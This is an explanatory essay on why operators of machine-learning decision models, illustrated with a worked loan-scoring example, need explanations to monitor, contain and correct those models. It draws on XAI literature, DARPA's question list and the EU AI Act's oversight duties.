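# Why machine-learning models need explanations: monitoring, control and the questions operators must be able to answer

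## What a learned decision model is, and what monitoring and controlling it involve

A learned decision model is a rule for turning facts about a case into a prediction or a decision. A computer program finds the rule by fitting it to past cases, so no person writes it. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, judges in parts of the United States consult them about a defendant's risk of committing another crime, and doctors use them to help with diagnosis. Work on making these models understandable is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. In this field, an explanation is information about why a model gave an output, or what would have changed it, in a form that a person can use.

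### How a program fits a model to past cases

Consider a lender with records of several thousand old loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower, which are the model's inputs, and the outcome: the borrower repaid or did not. A developer chooses a general form for the rule, for instance "multiply each input by a number and add up the results", and leaves the numbers open. These open numbers are the parameters, or weights. The training program starts from arbitrary weights, computes a prediction for each old loan, measures how far the predictions lie from the recorded outcomes, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It does this over and over until the error stops falling. Written out, training looks for the weights $w$ that make the average error as small as possible:

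$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the inputs of past case $i$, $y_i$ for its outcome, $f_w$ for the model with weights $w$, and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. The formula does not refer to causes or to what an experienced loan officer would find sensible. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that for most models that learn from cases with known outcomes, the only objective is to minimise error, and a model can do that through correlation alone.

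A small loan model is an example of what training can produce. It has three inputs: the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, the number of payments they have missed on earlier debts, and their years in their current job.

Score = 2 × income − 15 × missed payments + 3 × years in current job

The lender approves anyone who reaches 100 points. An applicant with average figures scores just under 100. Anna earns a little less than this applicant, has missed one more payment and changed jobs more recently, and she scores well below 100.

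| Applicant | Income (€ thousand) | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 45 | 1 | 6 | 90 − 15 + 18 = 93 | refusal |
| Anna | 40 | 2 | 4 | 80 − 30 + 12 = 62 | refusal |

The figures are invented, and the model is deliberately readable so that anyone can check an explanation of Anna's case by hand against the formula. Similar models are used in practice. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs. FICO's inputs include the applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments.

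Training would set the weights 2, −15 and 3 from the lender's records. If those records included many borrowers with Anna's figures who had repaid in full, a score of 62 would count as an error, and training would adjust the weights to raise it, perhaps by reducing the penalty for a missed payment.

### Why a large model contains no rule to read off

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of small calculating units. Each unit in the first layer takes its own weighted sum of income, missed payments and years in the job, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units in the second layer do the same with the first layer's results, and a final unit adds up the second layer's results to give a score. Even a small network like this, with two layers of 100 units, has 10,601 fitted numbers, compared with three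 in the loan formula.

The lender can print out all 10,601 numbers, but none of them is the number of points a missed payment takes off. Which units output zero depends on the whole application, so a second missed payment may lower one applicant's score a lot and another's not at all. The network is a rule in the sense that it computes a definite score for every applicant, but no part of it corresponds to a sentence such as "each missed payment takes off 15 points". Nothing in training favored such a part, because training aimed only to reduce the error. *Explainability*, a chapter of an open textbook on building machine-learning products, describes neural networks as opaque even to experts because the calculation runs through many weights and steps that have no intuitive meaning, often from inputs that have none either, such as single pixels.

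People call such a model a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box at least in the second sense, because its owner does not publish it. Publishing the model would not make it any less complex. In discussing COMPAS, *Explainability* points out that even with full access, it is not obvious that outsiders could interpret a model with thousands or millions of parameters.

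### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A person can learn the reasons behind an output in two broad ways. One is to use a readable model, whose actual rule a person can inspect. Lipton's strict test for this is whether a human can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan formula passes, as the table shows. Researchers call this property simulatability and usually list two weaker properties with it. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and step has its own meaning. It has algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's use of the term, if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance because they can prove that it always settles on the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties, but it applies algorithmic transparency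 to the path from input to output instead of to training.

A model's readability depends more on its size than on its type. Lipton warns that a linear formula with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore caps the depth of its decision trees before counting them as simulatable. Even a short formula can be misread. The −15 in the loan model is the weight of a missed payment when income and job tenure are also in the formula, and retraining the model without one of them may change that weight. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model's inputs also record old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

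A learned model can be simple enough for people to read. Rudin reproduces a model that predicts rearrest with three if-then rules about age and past crimes. The rules look as if a person wrote them, but a program found them by searching for patterns in data. Rudin reports that the model predicts as accurately as COMPAS.

The other way is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a model's behaviour afterwards. Such a method doesn't need access to the model's internals. An analyst can feed an opaque model many applications, record its decisions, and fit a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to those decisions. The analyst then reads the surrogate in place of the original. According to *Explainability*, outside auditors often work this way when a company lets them query a model but not look inside it.

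Surrogates can mislead. An analyst who saw only the lender's decisions might sum up the loan model as "it refuses people with two or more missed payments". This summary gives the right answer for Anna, but the wrong one for the average applicant, whom the lender refuses after a single missed payment, and for someone with Anna's record and an income of 60,000 euros, who gets 102 points and the loan. Even for Anna it misdescribes how the decision was made, because the formula contains no cut-off at two missed payments. The summary lacks faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

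Rudin holds that every explanation of this kind must be unfaithful somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also agree with a model's outputs while using a different rule. For example, many models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because these inputs correlate with race in the American data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the model does not contain. The first argument applies most strongly to explanations meant to stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "Anna's missed payments lowered her score", can be exactly true while leaving out most of the rule.

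That narrower statement concerns one decision, and explaining one decision is different from explaining the whole model. "Each missed payment costs 15 points" describes the loan model in general. "Anna got 80 points for income, lost 30 for missed payments and got 12 for her time in the job" describes her case. The second explanation follows from the first in a formula this simple, but not in a network. One common way to describe a whole network is to shuffle one input among the test cases, so that each applicant gets somebody else's number of missed payments, and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the model relies on that input across all applicants together, but the input may have had no effect on the decision about a particular applicant.

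Neither product shows that the rule is a good one. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. In this sense, the arithmetic fully explains Anna's 62 points, but it doesn't show whether people like her repay their loans, or why a missed payment should take off 15 points and not 5.

### Developer, operator and affected person

Developers, operators and affected people want different things from an explanation. The developer builds and trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can override, stop or replace it. An affected person is someone the model makes decisions about, such as Anna. A bank that trains its own loan model is both developer and operator. If it buys the model instead, it is only the operator and may know little about how the model was built.

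Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide the roles more finely, into six. In their loan example, they separate the customer-facing staff who use the system and pass on its verdict from the senior employees who decided what should follow from a given score. Both are part of the operator as defined above. The six roles also include the earlier borrowers whose data trained the model, and examiners such as a financial regulator. The paper's main point is that a system is interpretable *to* somebody, for some purpose. Developers want to improve the model's performance, and decision-makers want to make good decisions. A refused applicant wants to know how to get a better score or challenge the refusal, but the lender may not want to tell her too much in case applicants learn to game the model. *Explainability* reports that in practice developers are the main users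 of explanation tools, chiefly to find faults in their own models.

The European Union's AI Act uses slightly different terms. A "provider" is roughly the developer, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. The Act also uses "operator", but *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition defines it broadly to include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

### Monitoring and control

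Monitoring a model means noticing that its behaviour has changed or is wrong. For the loan model, a clerk might wonder why approvals have halved since March, or someone might count each month the borrowers who passed the threshold and then defaulted. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the word broadly, for any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. They sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own question. For functionality, the category closest to the loan officer's concern, the question is whether the system continues to work as intended. The other categories cover steady service across the system's infrastructure, quality and transparency for users, security against attack and misuse, compliance with rules, and effects on human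 flourishing at large.

Rao and colleagues argue that testing before release is not enough, because such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the conditions of real use, and because many AI systems give different outputs to the same input. They write mainly about generative systems, which produce text or images, and only their first reason applies to the loan model. It will give Anna 62 points every time, but the applicants or the economy may change after training, which is usually called drift. After three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues describe best practices, tested methods and even a common terminology for monitoring as still at an early stage.

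Control means changing what happens as a result of the model. The mildest form is to override a single output. For example, a loan officer looks at Anna's file, learns that both missed payments date from a hospital stay, and approves her despite her score of 62. The operator can also stop the model and send every application to staff, or repair the model by changing its rule. If the lender lowered the penalty for a missed payment from 15 points to 10, Anna's score would rise to 72 and the average applicant's to 98. Both would still be refused, but anyone with one missed payment and an old score of 95 or more would now get a loan. Unlike an override, a repair affects everyone with a missed payment on file, including people the lender never had in mind. The operator can also replace the model with another or stop using a model altogether.

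The AI Act, cited here from the European Commission's edition, requires much of this for systems it calls high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use and inform the provider if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The deployer must also tell people like Anna that they are subject to such a system. Banks already under EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. Under *Article 20*, the provider must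 correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer who reported it. Not all these duties are in force yet. A separate online edition of the Act gives, under *Article 26*, 2 December 2027 as the starting date of the deployer's duties for one class of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

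A widespread view in the field is that operators need explanations to monitor and control a model. On this view, operators who see only a model's inputs, outputs and error rate, and don't know why it decides as it does, cannot dependably notice that it has gone wrong, find out why, and change what it does without causing new problems. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* states without qualification that people can debug and audit machine-learning models only when they can interpret them.

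## The argument that control requires explanation, and the case against it

Written out in full, the argument behind this view has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To control a model is to choose an intervention, such as stopping the model or changing its rule, in the expectation that it will change how the model behaves.
2. Choosing well requires a correct belief about what produces that behaviour.
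3. Test scores show how often the model was right on a sample of cases. They don't show what produced its answers.
4. So an operator who wants to control a model needs explanations as well as test scores.

The loan model shows why this is plausible. Suppose approvals have halved since March, and the lender looks at Ben, a typical applicant who would have narrowly passed in February. Two different events could have pushed him below the 100-point threshold.

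| What happened in March | Income (€ thousand) | Missed payments on file | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1 | 5 | 100 − 15 + 15 = 100 | approval |
| The credit agency began to count every missed payment twice | 50 | 2 | 5 | 100 − 30 + 15 = 85 | refusal |
| Local wages fell | 42.5 | 1 | 5 | 85 − 15 + 15 = 85 | refusal |

If the agency is double-counting, halving the penalty for a missed payment restores Ben's score to 100. If wages fell, the same change raises his score only to 92.5 and needlessly weakens the penalty for missed payments. Lowering the threshold to 85 would get Ben his loan in both cases. But if the agency is double-counting, the lower threshold still excludes someone with an income of 58,000 euros, two real missed payments and five years in the job, whose score has dropped from 101 to 71. It also admits people with clean records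 and 86 points, whom the lender never meant to approve. The lender can't work out which change to make from approval counts, but it can by comparing a breakdown of Ben's score with his real payment history.

The premise about test scores is the easiest of the three to accept. Lipton makes the same point, noting that most common metrics need only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so anyone can compute them for any model, regardless of how it works inside. The premise about belief is more open to dispute, and so is the last step, since something other than an explanation might supply what the test scores leave out.

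### Goals that nobody can write down in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a more careful version of the argument. They begin with systems that need no explanation, such as postcode sorters, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance. In their view, explanation is unnecessary if bad results have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use.

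Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation becomes necessary when the goal is incomplete, meaning that nobody can state it fully enough to optimise or test for it. They distinguish this from uncertainty. A lender that estimates its default rate from 500 loans can calculate a margin of error for that estimate, but not for having left something it cares about out of the test. One of their examples is a clinical system that aims only to lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Another is fairness in lending, which may be too abstract to encode completely.

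Safety is a third case, because no one can list every situation in which a complex system may fail. The three-input loan model is small enough to avoid this problem. With incomes from 0 to 200 thousand euros in whole thousands, up to 20 missed payments and up to 40 years in a job, there are 173,061 possible applications, and a computer could score them all in moments. A model with 50 yes-or-no inputs has more than a quadrillion possible input combinations. Even with a complete list of outputs, the lender would still have to decide which were bad.

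Models sometimes fail in ways that nobody thought to test for. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. He thinks people generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they don't understand the systems well enough to foresee them. But an explanation may not have caught this one. An engineer who asked why the software had stopped at a real orange light might have learned that it responded to a round orange shape, which sounds like a good reason. To predict the mistake, the engineer would have needed to know what else the software would classify as a traffic light.

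Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude only that explanations are one of the ways to make the effects of an incomplete goal visible. This supports the premise that tests are not enough, but it leaves room for other remedies, and it is more about noticing a problem than choosing what to do about it.

Lipton also warns that people use the word "interpretability" for several aims that don't always overlap. They may want grounds for trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a decision, or assurance that it treats people fairly. Some of these don't require an explanation. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, a good enough record of accuracy provides it. If it means willingness to hand over control, Lipton suggests looking at which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control loses nothing if the model fails only where people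 fail too, but if it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be some advantage in supervising it. A lender can check this by comparing the model's mistakes with those of its staff.

The argument about control concerns a narrower aim, knowing what to change. Lipton asks anyone who offers post-hoc explanations to set a clear objective and show that the explanations achieve it. For control, they would have to show that operators with explanations choose better interventions. A finding that explanations make doctors more comfortable with a model would not show this.

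### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London disputes the premise about belief with examples from medicine, which *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) summarises. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They could do so safely because they had evidence of the effect, ideally from randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance and compare the results. Reasoning from mechanisms has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, preferring explainable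 models to more accurate ones will hurt patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

A trial of aspirin gives doctors the causal belief that the drug relieves pain, but not an explanation of how. The premise is therefore too strong. To choose an intervention well, an operator needs a correct belief about what it will do, and can sometimes get that belief by trying it. The lender could halve the penalty for a randomly chosen half of its applicants and compare repayment between the two halves.

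Buijsman (2023) replies that treatments are different from decisions. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. A learned model makes or supports decisions, so he thinks it should be compared with the doctor's reasoning or with a diagnostic machine such as an MRI scanner, whose workings people can explain in detail. This is a good answer to the complaint that critics hold models to a higher standard than doctors. It is a weaker answer to London's point when the question is control, because an operator wants to know how a model will respond to a change, much as a doctor wants to know what a different dose of a drug will do.

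The medical comparison has another weakness. Trials work well when results come back soon, when later patients resemble those in the trial, and when people can tolerate the failures along the way. Aspirin relieves a headache within hours, but a borrower may take years to default. Someone also has to propose the treatments to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, which supports London's low opinion of medical theory but also shows how expensive it is to search without a good theory. If the lender knows that the credit agency is double-counting, it has one repair to test rather than possibly dozens.

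### The same ends by other means

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, asks what people want explanations for and whether they could achieve the same ends without them. Buijsman (2026) describes her answers for two purposes, justification and preventing discrimination. Justification requires that a decision-maker have good grounds for relying on an output, and Krishnan argues that a sufficiently reliable process provides those grounds by itself. On discrimination, she argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal a bias, and that developers have a range of methods for reducing bias that do not require an explainable model.

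This objection goes further than London's because it applies to some repairs. The lender could compare approval rates for men and women who went on to repay, and adjust the model until the gap closed. The lender would then have changed the model's behaviour predictably without learning where the gap came from.

The method depends on somebody deciding to compare men and women. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which programs represent the meanings of words. Their gender bias was unintended, and people noticed it only afterwards. But people can also miss problems when they read a model's rule. The loan formula doesn't mention sex, and giving three points for each year in the current job looks harmless, yet it may lower the scores of people who left work to raise children. Counting outcomes for men and women would reveal this sooner than reading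 the formula would.

Two other critics, Durán and Jongsma, also hold that reliability is what matters, but they require more than a good test score. Buijsman (2026) illustrates their position with a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test and still count as unreliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Applying this standard requires knowing at least what information the model uses, which is already part of an explanation. Durán and Jongsma also object that any tool for explaining a model needs checking itself. This matters for repairs because a lender that trusts an unfaithful explanation may try to fix a rule that its model doesn't contain.

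Robbins (2019) raises a different difficulty in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that this person could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman (2023) answers that people can often judge what they can't define. They can tell whether someone has correctly identified a cat, and on the right basis, but they struggle to write a rule for what counts as a cat. Similarly, a loan officer can see that a double-counted payment is a bad reason to refuse a loan without being able to write a complete lending policy. This reply seems right, and it describes quite well how people would use explanations to oversee a model.

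### Containment and correction

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all interventions alike. An operator can limit the effect a model has by stopping it, capping its authority, or replacing it with people or a simple rule. This is containment. Correction means repairing the model so that it no longer makes a particular mistake.

When approvals halve in March, the lender can switch the model off and send every application to staff the same day. It needs to believe that the model is making the refusals and will stop once it is off. It doesn't need an explanation of the model, and it doesn't need to know whether the cause is double-counting or falling wages. This containment doesn't guarantee good decisions, because staff who read the same faulty credit reports might still refuse Ben. It can also be expensive, and the lender needs staff or a fallback rule ready.

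A cap may require slightly more knowledge. The lender could let the model approve loans but pass every refusal to a person, or let it decide only on loans under 5,000 euros. To choose between these, the lender has to know where the harm falls, which it can learn from its records, but it doesn't need to know why the harm falls there.

The argument is strongest when a model needs repair. Suppose the lender skips the diagnosis and retrains the model on recent loans, for which the agency has mistakenly counted every missed payment twice. If nothing else has changed, training will set the penalty at about 7.5 points for each missed payment on file, half the old 15. The new model will do well on recent cases, because each real missed payment appears twice and the penalties still add up to 15. Once the agency fixes its mistake, each missed payment will carry half the penalty it should. Testing on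 recent cases would not reveal this problem, because they all contain the same fault. Repair without diagnosis can work, as Krishnan's example shows, if the operator can measure exactly what needs to change and conditions stay as they were in the test. Otherwise, the operator needs to know what produced the error.

Recent writers still make the stronger claim that explainability "is necessary for humans to intervene in AI decisions" (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Liu and Xu write about meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, which requires that people can understand a system, intervene in it and answer for what it does. They give the example of a judge whose sentencing software recommends a heavy sentence. They argue that the judge cannot assess the recommendation without knowing whether it rests on the circumstances of the crime, earlier convictions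 or something else.

They have a point about overriding single decisions. A loan officer might learn that Anna missed both payments because she was in hospital. The breakdown shows that without the missed payments she would have 92 points, still 8 short, so the officer needs another reason to approve her. An officer who saw only "refusal" would naturally assume that the hospital stay was reason enough. Lipton compares a bare output to an adviser who answers a student's question about where to publish with only the name of a conference, which leaves the student unable to combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Even so, the officer could intervene without any explanation from the model, by assessing Anna's whole file independently and approving her.

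Some of Liu and Xu's own advice also counts against calling explanation "necessary" for control. They recommend start and stop controls for ordinary users, an emergency pause button on surgical robots that overrides whatever the robot is doing, and a single click that takes factory equipment out of the AI's control. All of these work without an explanation. Liu and Xu also cite Amazon, which halted a recruitment tool in 2018 because it discriminated against women. They say people were slow to spot the bias because the tool's training data and logic were undisclosed. If they are right, the lack of transparency delayed Amazon's discovery of the problem, but Amazon could still stop the tool.

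Containment can still exist in policy but not in practice. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise companies, regulators and researchers for using the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest that a system is safe. They call this "humanwashing" and compare it to greenwashing. They argue that part of the problem is that the phrase blurs the difference between having information and having control. When colleagues keep someone in the loop, she receives news and usually needn't act on it. In a robot's control loop, a controller receives sensor readings and sends back instructions that change what the machine does. A loan officer who gets a full breakdown of every score but can't change a decision is in the loop only in the first sense. They also cite Ben Green, who finds no empirical evidence that policies requiring human oversight improve matters, and warns that such policies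 can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm.

Their criticism applies to both sides of the dispute. It counts against the view that a supervisor with a stop button is enough, since the supervisor may never know when to press it. Adding explanations to the supervisor's screen would not answer the criticism either. Wilson and colleagues want evidence of what the people involved can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any effect.

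Buijsman (2026) defends explanations partly because people use them to correct a decision process over time. He admits that the explanations now available for AI systems typically fall short of this, but he doesn't think operators must therefore reject every opaque model. He proposes limiting the model's role so that people make the decision and can explain it without referring to the model, and he advises operators against having staff merely check its outputs. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. A lender could apply this advice by using a neural network to point out missing documents in Anna's file while a loan officer decides on the loan and gives the reasons.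 If the network began to overlook documents, the officer could still decide without it, but the developer would have to find out why it was missing them before repairing it with any confidence.

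## The questions an operator must be able to answer

Whether an operator needs an explanation or a test result depends on the question. The best-known list of questions comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective participants in the agency's new research programme, Gunning (2016) lists six questions a puzzled user might ask. Two concern a single output: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Two concern general performance: "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" The last two concern what the user should do next: "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

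### What DARPA planned to measure

The programme's intended user was someone who has to manage a system and depends on its decisions, recommendations or actions. Gunning gave two examples. An analyst uses a system to search a mass of video and other data. The system recommends items and gives reasons, and the analyst decides which to pursue. An operator sends autonomous aircraft on simulated missions, reviews an explanation of what they did, and decides which tasks to give them next. Neither is a developer or a person the model makes decisions about. At the lender, their closest counterpart is the loan officer with Anna's file.

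DARPA planned to judge explanations by five measures. The first was satisfaction, meaning how clear and useful users rated an explanation. The second was the user's mental model, meaning whether users understood single decisions and the system as a whole, knew its strengths and weaknesses, and could predict what it would do and how to intervene. The third was whether users did their own task better, and the fourth was whether they trusted and used the system appropriately afterwards. The fifth, listed as "Extra Credit" on Gunning's slide, was correctability, which covered finding and correcting errors.

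The briefing gives correction little emphasis elsewhere too. A list of aims includes conveying how to correct the system's mistakes, but adds "(perhaps)". In the description of the user the programme hoped to create, "How do I correct an error?" has become "I know why you erred", which covers only diagnosis. This makes sense for an analyst who can reject a recommendation but can't retrain the system. It also means that the programme put the least weight on correction, where the case for explanations is strongest.

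The measures can also disagree. A loan officer may find an explanation clear and still approve bad loans. The most relevant measures for control are task performance, correctability and the part of the mental model that concerns intervention, since control requires an operator to predict what an intervention will do. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) appeared while the evaluations were under way, and its abstract describes them as tests of user understanding, trust and task performance, without including correction.

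### Why this and not that

Researchers had sorted users' questions before DARPA did. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, studied programs that act on what their sensors detect, such as a phone that mutes itself in a meeting. Users who know what such a program did can ask why it did that, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if conditions changed, and how to get it to do what they want. For the loan model, a what-if question might be "What would Anna score with no missed payments?" (the answer is 92), and a how-to question might be "What would get her to 100 points?"

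*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents a longer list, a "question bank", built after interviews with 20 designers who worked on AI products. It keeps the why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions and adds others about the training data, the meaning of the output, the system's accuracy and its overall logic. It also includes the question of how much could change without altering the decision. Ben had exactly 100 points in February, so losing a single point would have changed the decision. An officer who knew this would treat his approval with more caution than that of an applicant with 140.

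Tim Miller (2019) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. He calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer identifies what made the difference between the fact and the foil, rather than listing every cause of the fact.

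Changing the foil can completely change the answer, even when both answers correctly explain the same refusal. Anna has 62 points. One approved applicant, like Anna, has two missed payments and four years in the job, but he earns 60,000 euros. He scores 102, and the whole 40-point gap comes from income. Another approved applicant earns 40,000 euros, as Anna does, but has no missed payments and seven years in the job. This applicant scores 101, and of the 39-point gap, 30 points come from missed payments, nine from time in the job and none from income.

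An operator who monitors a model often has a particular foil in mind, such as what the model did last month. If the lender asks why the model refused Ben in March when it would have approved him in February, the answer is the second missed payment on his file, which leads the lender to the credit agency's double-counting. If the lender instead asks why the model approved a colleague with the same file and a higher salary, the answer is income, which is true but doesn't help find the fault. An explanation tool that chooses the foil itself may therefore answer a different question from the operator's.

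Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested different explanations on more than 200 participants. Participants who were told why a system had acted as it did understood it better than those who were told why it had not acted differently. Miller's review is good evidence about what people mean by their questions, but it can't show which answers help them run a system.

### Which answers come from testing

What counts as an answer also depends on who is asking and when. In *Interpretability requirements*, University of York guidance on safety-critical systems, Ward expects end users to ask mainly about single decisions and developers to ask mainly about a model's general logic. One project may have to explain accidents after they happen, perhaps for legal reasons, while another may be unable to tolerate any accident, so its staff need to predict what the model will do.

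The table combines DARPA's six questions with the what-if and how-to questions. Testing here means comparing a model's outputs with the right answers on a sample of cases.

| Question | Who asks | When | What would count as an answer | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Loan officer, accident investigator | Before acting on an output, or after a complaint or accident | The inputs that led to this output, and how | Explanation |
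| Why not something else? | Loan officer, monitoring staff | When an output is unexpected | What separates this case from one with the expected output | Explanation |
| What if an input were different? | Loan officer, developer | During the review of a case | The output for the altered case | Another run of the model |
| How could the output change? | Affected person, loan officer | After a refusal | Changes to the inputs that would alter the decision | Explanation |
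| When do you succeed? | Buyer, regulator | Before release, then at intervals | Accuracy for each type of case | Testing |
| When do you fail? | Buyer, regulator, monitoring staff | Before release, then continuously | Types of case with many or costly errors | Mostly testing |
| When can I trust you? | Loan officer, pilot | At each output | Whether this case resembles those on which the model did well | Mostly testing |
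| How do I correct an error? | Developer, operator | After someone finds an error | A change that removes the error and causes no new ones | Explanation to find the change, testing to confirm it |

An operator can learn a lot about when a model fails by testing it. Suppose 20 of the lender's 100 self-employed borrowers defaulted, compared with 30 of the other 900. The model is doing much worse with self-employed applicants, so the lender can send their applications to staff instead. The same test would be just as reliable if a neural network had made the decisions.

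Testing has gaps, though. Somebody has to think of counting the self-employed separately, even though occupation isn't one of the model's inputs. The lender also learns only whether the people it lent to repaid, so it can't tell from its records how many refused applicants would have done so. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them. Explaining the refusals wouldn't answer this either, but explanations can help the lender anticipate failures. Anyone who reads the loan formula can work out that double-counting would take 15 points off an applicant's score for each missed payment, even if no test case contains the fault.

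"Why not something else?" is different, because two models can have identical test results but different answers to it. Suppose one model refuses everyone with two or more missed payments, while another refuses everyone who earns less than 42,000 euros. If these are the same people in the lender's test cases, the models make the same decisions and the same errors on every case. Both refuse Anna, the first because of her missed payments and the second because of her income, and the test results cannot show which model the lender has.

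The lender could show this by entering Anna's application again with no missed payments, since the first model would then approve her and the second would still refuse. The lender can learn from this test without knowing whether Anna would repay. The result shows what would have changed the decision, so it is already a small explanation. An analyst can try such changes by hand when a model has three inputs, but with 50 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,225 ways to change just two, so the analyst needs a method for choosing which to try.

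### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to answer several of these questions. Under Article 13, a provider must make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which its use may create risks. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to give information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A company that sells the loan model would always have to tell the lender how accurate the model is, but it could more easily dispute how much it must help explain Anna's score.

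In the European Commission's edition, which includes the 2026 amendments, Article 14 requires that overseers can override and stop a system. They must also understand its relevant capacities and limitations, which correspond to DARPA's questions about success and failure, and be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This wording doesn't require a reason for every output, and it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

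If a remote biometric system identifies someone, for instance from a camera image, the article bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. People who compare the photographs themselves can catch a false match without knowing how the system produced it. Refused borrowers and other affected people have separate rights to information under the Act's Article 86 and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

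None of this applies yet, because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties so that technical standards could be ready first. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, for example in employment, education or law enforcement. The Act also puts the credit scoring of individuals in this group. For safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is less clear. A lender that introduces its model before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design might therefore never have to give its staff the understanding that Article 14 describes.

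Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as Mayer Brown summarises it, a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role, so it cannot be exempted from the high-risk rules as a preparatory tool, even if a person makes the final decision. Referring that person to relevant data could count as preparatory. A network that only points out missing documents in Anna's file might qualify for the exemption, but one that scores her would not.

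### Explanations in the time available

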